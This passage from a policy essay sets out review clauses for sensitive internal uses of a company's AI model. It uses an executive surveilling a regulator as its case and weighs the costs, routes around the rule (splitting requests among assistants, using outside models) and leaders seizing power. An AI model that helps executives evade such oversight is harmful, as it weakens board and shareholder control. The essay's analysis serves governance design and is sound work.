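- Any employee, reviewer or model may refer any other request for review.
- Nobody may approve their own request or a superior's. Executives' requests go to reviewers whom the independent directors appoint.
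- Outside auditors check at least one in ten negative determinations every quarter.
- The directors review the wording every six months.

Directors and auditors appear in clause 1 because of another Forethought rule, that AI shouldn't help executives weaken oversight by the board or shareholders.

Under this entry, the press officer needs no approval. The executive's single request falls under clause 2. If he splits the task, the timeline of house purchases falls under clause 1, and the reviewer sees everything else he has asked about the regulator in the past 90 days. The security team and the researcher still set off false alarms, but the security team doesn't have to wait, and the researcher files one form for the whole test.

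An executive could still get the ten requests through by never typing the regulator's name or by splitting them among four assistants. Clause 3 forbids both, but enforcing it depends on honesty or a leak.

### Cost, evasion and discouraged work

A manager would probably object first that the screening software, reviewers and delay take resources from a company racing its competitors. The second automated check cuts the invented figure from 168 hours a day to less than ten, and project approvals would reduce it further. Forethought also gives a reason to make the rule less burdensome. A leader who wants to remove a safeguard will find that easier if it slows everyone down, because they can truthfully give the delay as their reason.

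Evasion is harder to answer. The executive could use a competitor's public model or hire a private investigator, and no entry about internal use would cover either. That gap existed before the company built its unreleased model, and the entry is meant to stop the model from making the job much easier. Splitting the task leaves a trail, and using assistants means more people know something about it.

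The chief executive could also try to abolish the list. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity came up. If changes to the list need the directors' consent, the chief executive would at least have to ask them and probably explain why.

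The last objection is that people will drop useful work to avoid the forms. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that infectious-disease experts raised much the same objection to the 2026 gain-of-function rules. In an AI company, the safety researcher is likely to be among those who drop work. Without her surveillance test, the company won't know what its model can do, and an executive who secretly tries using it for surveillance may be the first to find out.

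A company can measure this effect much better than a virology funder can. Its systems can record when someone abandons a request after seeing the approval form, and compare how often each team used the model before and after the entry took effect. If the security team's use falls by half in the first month, a reviewer can ask the team why, and the directors can narrow the entry at the next revision.
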